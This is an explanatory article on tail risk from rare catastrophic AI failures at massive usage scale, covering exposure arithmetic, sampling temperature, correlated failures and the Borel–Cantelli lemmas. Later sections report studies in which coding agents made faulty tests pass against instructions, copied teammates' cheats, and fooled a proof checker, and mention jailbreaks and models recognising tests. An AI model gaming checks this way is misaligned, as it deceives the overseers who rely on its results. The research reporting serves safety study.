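# Tail risk of rare catastrophic failures in AI systems run over very many trials

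## Rare failures and the scale at which AI systems are used

In everyday usage, the tail risk of an AI system is the risk from failures that are very unlikely on any single use and very harmful when they happen. It matters because people use a popular system an enormous number of times. Suppose a chatbot gives out working instructions for a weapon once in every hundred million replies. It will pass almost any test its developer can run, but if people send it 2.6 billion messages a day, it will give out those instructions about 26 times a day.

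*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the consumer version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, sent 2,627 million messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. The count excludes business plans. By December 2026 more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, a Russian-language account of a Bloomberg story based on OpenAI's data. In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent about 26 messages each per week. At that rate 1.2 billion users would send roughly 4.4 billion messages a day. The rate may well have risen, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people in a sample of recent accounts sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

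Software sends queries too, and companies usually measure that traffic in tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes (a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that Google's models handle nearly 32 billion tokens a minute from outside developers' programs, or about 46 trillion a day. Nobody outside Google can convert this into a number of queries, since a query may be ten tokens long or a hundred thousand, but an average of 10,000 tokens would mean 4.6 billion queries a day.

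Safety tests use far fewer queries than deployed systems receive. An evaluation set typically holds hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led from the AI company Anthropic. In June 2025, ChatGPT received a thousand queries every thirtieth of a second. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study, which has the same title, gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safety training. Testers might try a jailbreak thousands of times, see it fail every time and dismiss it, only for it to work after a million attempts in the real world.

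Tests can also mislead for reasons other than scale. The queries in a test may differ from those that users send, a problem known as distribution shift. Developers can reduce it by collecting queries from a small early release, though Jones and colleagues point out that this does nothing about changes over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that models can generally recognise evaluations as tests. Even if test queries and real queries come from exactly the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues assume for their analysis, a test of a thousand queries can still miss failures that will appear in a hundred thousand.

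### Trials, exposure and catastrophic failure

A *trial* is one use of the system that could end in failure. A natural choice of trial is one query for a chatbot, one whole run for an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps), and one mile for a driverless car. The *per-trial failure probability*, p, is the chance that a single trial ends in the failure in question, and the *exposure*, n, is the number of trials that will occur while the system is in service. The expected number of failures is n × p.

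In that product, n and p must use the same unit. An agent run may contain hundreds of calls to a model, so a failure probability per call and a failure probability per run can differ by a factor of hundreds. They must also refer to the same set of trials. In the running example of Jones and colleagues, the n queries are all attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas. If one message in a million is such an attempt, a service with 2.6 billion messages a day faces about 2,600 attempts a day, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Using all 2.6 billion messages as n is equally valid, but then p must be a million times smaller. Combining n from one convention with p from the other gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of a million.

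A *catastrophic failure* is one so severe, or so hard to reverse, that even one occurrence is unacceptable. Developers can reduce the rate of mild failures, such as clumsy translations, over time, partly by observing what goes wrong, but they need the expected number of catastrophic failures, n × p, to be far below one over the system's whole life in service. At the June 2025 rate, ChatGPT's consumer users send about 960 billion messages a year, so a failure probability of one in a trillion per message would still mean about one failure a year on average. A test of a few thousand queries cannot distinguish that probability from one in a million.

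### What "tail risk" can mean

Writers use the phrase in at least three ways, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

In finance and insurance, "tail" usually refers to the far end of a distribution of losses, and so to *severity*, meaning how bad things get in the worst few percent of cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for *low probability*. Its tail consists of the outputs that a model hardly ever produces, and it estimates the chance of a harmful one, however bad the harm. A failure can have either property without the other. For example, a medical chatbot might recommend a lethal dose in one answer out of fifty, which is severe but not rare, or misspell the last word of one reply in a billion, which is rare but trivial.

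Statisticians also use "tail" for the largest values in a sample. The tallest of a million people will almost certainly be taller than the tallest of a hundred, and extreme value theory describes how that maximum grows with the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues apply the theory to queries. Each query has some probability of producing a bad output, and they study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries increases. Queries in this tail are rare, but one of them may produce the failure quite often, perhaps one time in three.

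Here "rare" will refer to probability and "catastrophic" to severity. "Worst case" will refer to the top of a ranking.

### How a language model produces an output

The reason one query can have both safe and unsafe outcomes lies in the way a language model writes. The model is a mathematical function. Its input is a piece of text, and its result is a score for every token in its vocabulary, a list of many thousands, with higher scores for tokens that fit better as the next piece of the text. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

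P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the query and the tokens before it.

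Temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. At T = 1 the scores are unchanged. A lower temperature magnifies the differences between them, so the highest-scoring token is chosen more often, and a higher temperature shrinks them. In the limit where T goes to zero, the highest-scoring token is always chosen, with no random draw. This is called *greedy* choice.

A toy example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose someone asks a model for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The model's first token can only be "Sorry", which always leads to a refusal, or "Sure", which always leads to the help requested, and "Sorry" scores 9.21 points higher.

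| Temperature | Chance that the reply begins with "Sure" |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 100 million |
| Greedy choice | 0 |

The model and the query are the same in every row. At temperature 1, a person who sends the query 10,000 times gets, on average, 9,999 refusals and one helpful reply.

Jones and colleagues call this chance the *elicitation probability* of a query: the probability that an output sampled for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. In symbols,

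p_elicit(x) = E[B(o)], with o drawn from the model's outputs for x,

where x is the query, o is an output, and B(o) is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. E stands for the average over all possible outputs, each weighted by its probability. In the toy example p_elicit is 0.0001 at temperature 1. Under greedy choice it can only be 0 or 1, because the same query always gives the same output.

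A single reply reveals very little about this number, because a refusal looks the same whether the elicitation probability is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Someone who sends the toy request a hundred times at temperature 1 has about a 99% chance of seeing only refusals. Angell and colleagues found similar requests for real models, to which safety-trained models gave a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. They consider brute-force sampling on that scale too expensive as a routine test, so much of the research in this area looks for ways to avoid it.

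The number also depends on the grader, meaning the person, program or model that assigns B(o). Angell and colleagues use a model that rates each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and count 0.75 or more as harmful. Jones and colleagues sometimes check only whether a keyword appears, such as "bleach" in an answer about chlorine gas. A reply that warns people never to mix bleach with vinegar would pass that check, so if the elicitation probability is one in a million by keyword, the probability of a reply that would help a poisoner may be quite a bit smaller.

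### Two sources of randomness

The outcome of a trial depends on which query arrives, since users send many kinds and nobody chooses the mix, and on which output the software samples for that query. The per-trial failure probability p is therefore the average of p_elicit(x), the probability that query x produces a failure, over the queries that users send.

Three systems can have the same average failure probability, p, of one in a million but differ in how the risk is spread across queries. In System A, every query has an elicitation probability of one in a million. In System B, one query in a thousand is risky, and it fails one time in a thousand. In System C, one query in a million fails every time, and the rest never fail. A developer tests each system on 1,000 queries picked at random from real use, first drawing one output per query and then 10,000 per query.

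| System | Chance of seeing any failure, 1 output per query | Chance of seeing any failure, 10,000 outputs per query |
|---|---|---|
| A: risk spread evenly | 0.1% | over 99.99% |
| B: risk in 1 query per 1,000 | 0.1% | about 63% |
| C: risk in 1 query per million | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A test with one output per query can't distinguish the systems. Ten million outputs would almost certainly reveal System A's failure, but would reveal System C's only if the fatal query were among the thousand tested. Greedy choice would prevent System A's failures, provided that a safe token has the highest score at every step, but would not change System C. In service, System A has no particular query that the developer could find and block. System C does, and anyone who discovers it can repeat the failure at will, but the developer can also find the query in the logs and block it.

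Real models seem to lie between these extremes, with the risk spread very unevenly across queries. Jones and colleagues report that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit harmful answers. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A low probability of harm for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence about other phrasings.

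Rare failures can depend on which query arrives and on which output the system samples for it, and estimation methods differ in which of these they address. Angell and colleagues observe that most safety evaluations vary the queries but draw only one or a few outputs for each, which leaves variation among outputs to the same query almost unexamined. Their method focuses on the outputs for a fixed query. Jones and colleagues start from each test query's elicitation probability and extrapolate to the far larger number of queries the system will receive in use.

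All of this work addresses three questions. How does a tiny probability of failure per trial add up over billions of trials? Will every possible failure happen given enough trials, or does that hold only under certain conditions? If a failure has never appeared in testing, what can anyone conclude about its probability?

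## How small failure probabilities add up

The expected number of failures, n × p, is an average. A developer who cannot accept even one catastrophic failure needs a different number, the *aggregate risk*, which is the probability of at least one failure in the n trials. The easiest way to find it is through the opposite event. A trial that fails with probability p goes well with probability 1 − p. Suppose the trials are independent, so that knowing how one trial went is no help in predicting another. Then two trials both go well with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case something has failed, so

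P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, which gives a handier form:

P(at least one failure) ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

For a million trials, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the two formulas differ only in the seventh decimal place. The second formula depends only on the product of n and p, so it gives the same aggregate risk for a billion trials at one in a billion.

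| Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.95% |

The average number of failures, np, is often mistaken for the probability of at least one failure. When np = 1, that probability is 63%. The other 37% of cases have no failures, and the average is still one because 26% of cases have two or more. Angell and colleagues make this mistake in a footnote. They imagine a model that receives a million queries a day and gives a harmful output to one in a million, and they write 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ nε = 1, where ε is the failure probability. They are right that such a model would average one harmful output a day, but the left-hand side equals 0.63, and the model would give no harmful outputs on about 134 days a year.

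The shortcut works well when np is far below one (at np = 0.1 it gives 10% instead of 9.5%), and it never underestimates the risk. This holds even if the trials are not independent, because adding up their failure probabilities counts every case with several failures more than once. So a developer who keeps np at 0.01 has an aggregate risk of at most 1%. With 960 billion messages a year, that requires a failure probability of about one in a hundred trillion per message.

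### The wait for the first failure

The chance that the first failure comes later than trial k is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the average wait is 1/p trials. The median is shorter, about 0.69/p, because a few very long waits pull the average up. At ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic, a failure with a probability of one in a trillion per message would take 381 days to arrive on average, but half the time it would arrive within 264 days. It has a 5% chance of arriving within the first 20 days and a 5% chance of taking more than three years. An early failure is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was wrong.

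If p is known and constant, a system that has run for a year without the failure is as likely to have it on its next trial as it was on its first.

### When some queries are riskier than others

Real queries differ in their elicitation probabilities, so the product needs a separate factor for each one. Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk of n queries, with one output sampled for each, as

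1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. The result is never smaller than the largest pᵢ and never larger than the sum of them all. If every pᵢ is small, it is close to 1 − e^(−sum).

If one of 100,000 queries produces the failure a third of the time and each of the others does so one time in a billion, the aggregate risk, meaning the chance of at least one failure, is 33%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the one query, and blocking it reduces the risk to 0.01%. If each query instead fails one time in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single query looks alarming and blocking any one of them barely reduces it.

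Sorting the queries into bands by elicitation probability, each band ten times lower than the last, shows which case a real system is closer to. If each band has fewer than five times as many queries as the one above it, the top band holds more than half of the risk. If each has more than ten times as many, each band carries more risk than the one above it. For example, one query at 0.1, three at 0.01 and nine at 0.001 contribute 0.1, 0.03 and 0.009 expected failures. With one query at 0.1, thirty at 0.01 and nine hundred at 0.001, the contributions are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, so fixing only the worst query removes less than a tenth of the total.

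For a given sum of failure probabilities, at least one failure is more likely when the probabilities are unequal. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. If 999,999 of them never fail and one always does, the chance is 100%. The difference matters only when some individual pᵢ is large.

### Long tasks

An agent's run is itself a series of trials. If each of T steps has a probability e of a fatal mistake, the run fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ. An agent that takes 500 steps, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal mistake, fails on 4.9% of its runs. To reduce that to one run in a billion, its developer would need to lower the chance of a fatal mistake to about two in a trillion per step.

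A failure probability of one in a billion per run may still be too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, worry about single runs in which an agent deletes a production database or carries out an irreversible financial transaction. They point out that more than a billion people may one day run agents continuously. If a billion people each started ten runs a day, a one-in-a-billion failure would happen about ten times a day.

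The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used the same arithmetic to argue that today's language models are a dead end. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token after another. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as answers get longer. At e = 1%, only 37% of 100-token answers would be correct, and the chance of a correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens. In 2023 posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun granted that training can make e smaller but argued that it cannot remove the problem. He later repeated the case at a New York University seminar, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

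The algebra is right, so any fault must lie in its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three: that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model can never recover from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might correct itself.

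Recovery changes the result a great deal. Miranda suggests modelling a system that goes off track with probability a at each step and, once off track, gets back with probability r. In the long run the system is off track a/(a + r) of the time, however long the output is. With a = 1% and r = 20%, that share is 4.8%, so the system has about a 95% chance of being on track at step 1,000. LeCun's formula, which has no recovery, gives 0.004%. Miranda proposes testing which model fits real systems that work with an automatic checker, but gives no results yet.

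There is evidence that language models can recover from errors in their reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning on mathematics problems and found that every model they tested could correct them, including models whose makers had not advertised any training for self-correction. Some corrections were explicit, with phrases such as "Wait a minute, let me double-check that".

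In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that the per-token error rate e is constant. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, and they argue that errors on the rest hardly matter. An answer with k key tokens would then be correct with a probability of roughly (1 − e)ᵏ. At e = 1%, a 1,000-token answer with 90 key tokens is right 40% of the time. But if the share stays at 9%, a 10,000-token answer is right only about 0.01% of the time, so accuracy still falls exponentially, though more slowly. Their prediction of a gentler decline depends on the hypothesis that k grows more slowly than the length of the text, and they acknowledge that nobody has fitted the model to data.

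An error may also raise the chance of later errors, because it stays in the text that the model reads at its next step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates this with a failure probability at step t of q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the probability at the first step and c is the strength of the effect. If c were 1%, step 200 would be about seven times as likely to fail as step 1. This formula, too, is untested.

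LeCun's argument is therefore weak for ordinary mistakes, but it is stronger for catastrophic failures than its critics' examples suggest, because catastrophic failures cannot be undone. An agent that notices at step 90 that it misread a number at step 40 can go back and lose only some time, whereas an agent that has deleted the only copy of a database cannot recover it. Catching a bad plan before carrying it out lowers e, but whatever probability of an irreversible act remains at each step still adds up over the run.

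### When trials share a cause

Every formula so far, except the upper limit np, assumes that the trials are independent. If they aren't, two systems with the same average failure probability can behave very differently.

In the earlier comparison, System A failed on one trial in a million, whatever the query. A new system, System D, has a one in a thousand chance of containing a hidden flaw. If it does, each trial fails with a probability of one in a thousand, and if it doesn't, the system never fails.

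| Over a million trials | System A | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure probability per trial | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Average number of failures, if there are any | 1.6 | 1,000 |

System D's expected number of failures is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, but the actual number is always either zero or about a thousand.

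Mathematicians explain the gap with Jensen's inequality, a result about averages on curved lines. Plot the chance of at least one failure, f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, against p. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens out, since no probability can exceed one. On a curve that bends this way, averaging the heights at several points always gives less than the height at the average point:

average of f(p) ≤ f(average of p)

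For System D, the height is 0 with probability 0.999 and practically 1 with probability 0.001, so the average height is 0.001. The height at the average p, one in a million, is 0.63. A flawed System D counts as having failed after one failure, so the other 999 failures don't raise that chance.

Very little dependence between trials is enough to produce this. The correlation between the outcomes of any two trials of System D is only 0.001, where 1 means they always match. A correlation that small would be hard to notice by comparing pairs of trials, yet over a million trials it lowers the chance of at least one failure from 63% to 0.1%.

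System D is much safer than System A if the first failure does all the harm, as with a leaked recipe that can't be recalled, provided that the one in a thousand estimate is right. It is also easier to test, since 10,000 trials would almost certainly reveal the flaw if it is there, but would show a failure in System A only 1% of the time. If each failure adds more harm, the two systems are equally harmful on average, but System D's harm comes all at once. At ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic, a flaw that affects one message in a thousand would cause about 109,000 failures in the hour it might take someone to notice and undo the change.

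Copies of one language model have a lot in common with System D. They all run the same weights, the numbers that training produced, so a flaw that training left in one is in all of them. A thousand human employees, by contrast, had different upbringings, so their blind spots differ at least somewhat. The developer usually also puts the same instructions, the system prompt, in front of every conversation, so a badly worded sentence there reaches every user. Updates also go out to many users at the same time.

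Once the weights and the prompt are fixed, the random draws for separate queries are independent. But the trials all share the same failure probability p, which nobody knows. A developer's best estimate of one in a million could mean that every plausible version of the model fails about that often (System A), or that most versions never fail and a few fail constantly (System D).

### Separately written programs

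Instead of running copies of one program, engineers can use *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the program separately. They then run all the versions and use the answer that most of them give. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only about three inputs in a million. The gain is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs.

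Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

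Of the programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates and the product formula for unequal trials to calculate that, if failures were independent, two or more programs should fail together on about 126 inputs. They observed 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

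The programmers had not copied one another, since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Several students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but false in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees means the same thing. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people make mistakes on the same parts. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had studied one small program, and that N-version programming might still improve reliability, but by less than the theory predicts.

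Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI in place of the students. They used the original specification and the same 200 admission tests, which 48 of 69 AI-written programs passed. In a million inputs, there were 429 on which two or more programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, even though they came from different companies' models and were written in three programming languages.

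Voting did reduce failures. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures dropped from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the single-program average came from one very poor program, though, which a majority easily outvotes. Voting removed mistakes peculiar to one program but not those that programs shared, and the worst group still failed on 419 inputs.

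If the versions come from the same model, the gain shrinks further. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. Majority voting among five solutions achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, but only 24% when all five came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, than on typical ones, which weakens the case for relying on diversity to handle rare events. The twelve models were not the strongest available in 2026, so the exact percentages may not carry over to better ones.

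When failures are rare enough, experiments like these cannot show whether programs fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli conclude that no test can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability levels that life-critical systems need. Measuring how often two programs fail together is harder than measuring how often either one fails, because joint failures are rarer.

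### Failures that spread

In all these experiments the programs ran separately. Agents that work in teams read each other's output, so one failure can cause another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution could not pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

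Vaid ran most of the experiments on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which a program labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat in the file also made other OpenAI models cheat more often. The share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra started at 17% and reached 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

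Having an AI reviewer check the submissions only partly solved the problem. It rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the file, almost always labeled "rejected", cheated as well. Vaid suggests that cheats spread both because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the code shows a method that passes where every honest attempt fails. The second reason would explain why rejected cheats still spread.

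Vaid found that a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received instructions with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and instructions without it. If a developer included a similar sentence in the prompt for every copy of a model, the failure rate would jump across all copies at once, and tests run without the sentence would not reveal the increase.

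To test how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, this time without labels, in which each agent could see its six neighbours' latest code. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the other 191 agents rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

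When failures spread between agents, the expected number of failures rises, because each failure can cause more. System D's hidden flaw bunches failures together without changing their expected number. Testing agents one at a time therefore underestimates p, even as an average, for agents that will work together. The upper limit np still holds, but only if p is the probability that an agent in the network fails.

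On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. When the honest agents in a network posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12% after three rounds instead of reaching 30%. But in a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the file already showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are much better evidence about copying than about how often a first failure occurs.

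A Google DeepMind study suggests that the first failure can arise without anyone planting it. According to Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro were working on 71 mathematical problems when one found a way to fool the program that checked proofs. Accepted proofs went automatically into a shared library, where other agents found the trick and used it on other problems. Some agents checked the suspicious proofs, warned the others and filed complaints. Unwanted behaviour also seems to have spread between agents in a real incident. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, however, the strength of the effect is not yet clear, because the agents that joined in may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

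## When it is true that anything possible eventually happens

If a system's trials are independent and all have the same failure probability p above zero, a failure eventually happens with probability 1, because the chance of n trials without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, shrinks towards zero as n grows. In practice, failure probabilities change as developers patch models and users find new ways to misuse them, and trials are not independent because they share causes. The Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two results from probability theory, show when a possible failure is still certain to happen.

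### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

Let pₜ be the probability that trial t ends in failure, and imagine that the trials never stop. The sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … either approaches a finite number or grows without limit. The first lemma is about finite sums:

if Σ pₜ < ∞, then P(infinitely many failures) = 0

The lemma holds no matter how strongly the trials depend on one another. The sum of the failure probabilities is the expected number of failures over the endless series, and that number would be infinite if there were any chance of infinitely many failures. The lemma still allows a finite number of failures, perhaps thousands.

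The second lemma needs independent trials:

if Σ pₜ = ∞ and the trials are independent, then P(infinitely many failures) = 1

The proof uses the fact that 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x). The chance of no failure from trial m to trial n is therefore at most e^(−(pₘ + … + pₙ)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows without limit. Another failure is certain after trial m, however large m is, so failures never stop.

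If the trials are not independent, the second Borel–Cantelli lemma may not hold. Suppose System D has a one in a thousand chance of containing a hidden flaw and can fail only if the flaw is present. Averaged over both possibilities, its chance of failing on any given trial is one in a million. Over endless trials those probabilities add up to infinity, yet System D has a 99.9% chance of never failing.

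The remedy is to replace pₜ with the *hazard* hₜ, the probability that trial t fails given that no earlier trial has. The chance of a clean run is then

P(no failure in n trials) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

A trial's hazard is its chance of failure given that no earlier trial failed. The chance of getting through a run of trials without a failure is the product of one minus each hazard, however the trials depend on each other. If the hazards add up to infinity, this product tends to zero and a failure is certain. If they add up to a finite number and none of them equals 1, the system has a chance above zero of never failing. A similar rule covers repeated failures, using each trial's probability of failure given the whole history, including past failures. Failures never stop in the histories where those probabilities add up to infinity, and eventually stop in the others.

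System D's hazard starts at one in a million and falls with each success, because each success makes it more likely that the flaw is absent. After 10,000 clean trials the hazard is about one in 22 billion. The hazards over all trials add up to 0.001, so the system will probably never fail.

### How fast a hazard has to fall

A hazard can fall to zero and still make failure certain. Suppose that the hazard at trial t is 1/t, starting from t = 2. The chance of passing trial t is (t − 1)/t, so the chance of surviving to trial T is

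1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (T − 1)/T = 1/T

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. This tends to zero, so the system will certainly fail. The average wait is nevertheless infinite, because a few systems last so extraordinarily long.

Now suppose that the hazard is 1/t², again from t = 2. The chance of passing trial t is (t − 1)(t + 1)/t², and most of the terms cancel again:

(1 × 3)/(2 × 2) × (2 × 4)/(3 × 3) × … × (T − 1)(T + 1)/T² = (T + 1)/(2T)

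This tends to 1/2. Failure is possible on every trial, yet half of such systems never fail.

| Hazard at trial t | No failure by trial 10 | No failure by trial 1,000 | No failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 91% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/t | 10% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/t² | 55% | 50.05% | 50% |

Even if a hazard falls fast enough that catastrophe isn't certain, the chance of avoiding it forever may be small. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers the hazard of a catastrophe that ends civilisation or ruins it for good. In one example, the hazard at time t is (1 + t)^(k−2), where a larger k means that dangerous technology advances faster. If k is below 1, the total hazard over all time is finite and equals 1/(1 − k). The chance of never having a catastrophe is then 37% at k = 0, 14% at k = 0.5 and 0.005% at k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the chance is zero.

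Adding backups can make a hazard fall. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, imagines data on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in any year. The owner adds one drive a year and rebuilds any that fail, so year n begins with n copies, and the chance of losing them all that year is 0.5ⁿ. These hazards add up to 1, and the data has a 28.9% chance of lasting forever. This assumes that drives fail independently. If each year also carries a constant chance, however small, that one event destroys every copy, the chance of lasting forever is zero. The faults that Knight and Leveson found in separately written programs are a similar common cause of failure, since adding programs with the same fault does not remove it.

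### What the saying needs

A possible failure is certain to happen eventually only if four conditions hold.

The failure must have a probability above zero. In the toy example with "Sorry" and "Sure", a model under greedy choice refuses every request, even the trillionth. (Whether real language models give every output a positive probability is a separate question.) An event can also be possible and still have probability zero. If someone draws a number at random between 0 and 1, any number could come up, but each exact number has probability zero, so even someone who kept drawing forever would, with probability 1, never draw exactly 0.5.

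The hazard must not shrink too fast. In the 1/t² example it does, but many hazards don't shrink at all. According to *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a human's risk of death rises exponentially with age on top of a constant risk, while species die out at a constant rate, a rule known as van Valen's law. A human or species that follows these patterns forever is certain to die.

A possible failure is certain to happen eventually only if the trials continue indefinitely. If a developer retires a chatbot after a year and 960 billion messages, a failure with a probability of one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) per message has only about a 0.1% chance of happening. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies similar reasoning to humanity, which may face only a limited number of threats. In one version, the chance of facing exactly N threats is (1 − s)sᴺ and humanity survives each with probability q,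 so the chance of surviving them all is (1 − s)/(1 − sq). With four threats expected (s = 0.8) and a 90% chance of surviving each, that chance is 71%.

There must also be no hidden fixed fact that makes the failure impossible in this particular system. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of ordinary coins and coins with two heads. Someone picks a coin without looking and tosses it forever. Before the first toss, the chance of tails on any toss is 25%, but half the time tails never comes up. The 25% partly reflects the tosser's ignorance about which kind of coin it is, and more tosses reduce that ignorance without changing the coin.

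The same can be true of a developer's "one in a million" estimate. If the model fails at random, as System A does, it will eventually fail if it is run enough times. If the estimate mostly reflects uncertainty about whether the model has a hidden flaw, as with System D, the model will probably never fail, however many people use it.

### Certain in the limit, unlikely in practice

The theorems apply to infinite sequences of trials, but any real system runs a finite number. The useful question is therefore whether a failure is likely within the trials the system will actually run.

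In 1989 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller formulated the law of truly large numbers, which *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* quotes as "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." In their example, a coincidence that happens to one person in a million each day will happen about 250 times a day among 250 million people, or close to 100,000 times a year.

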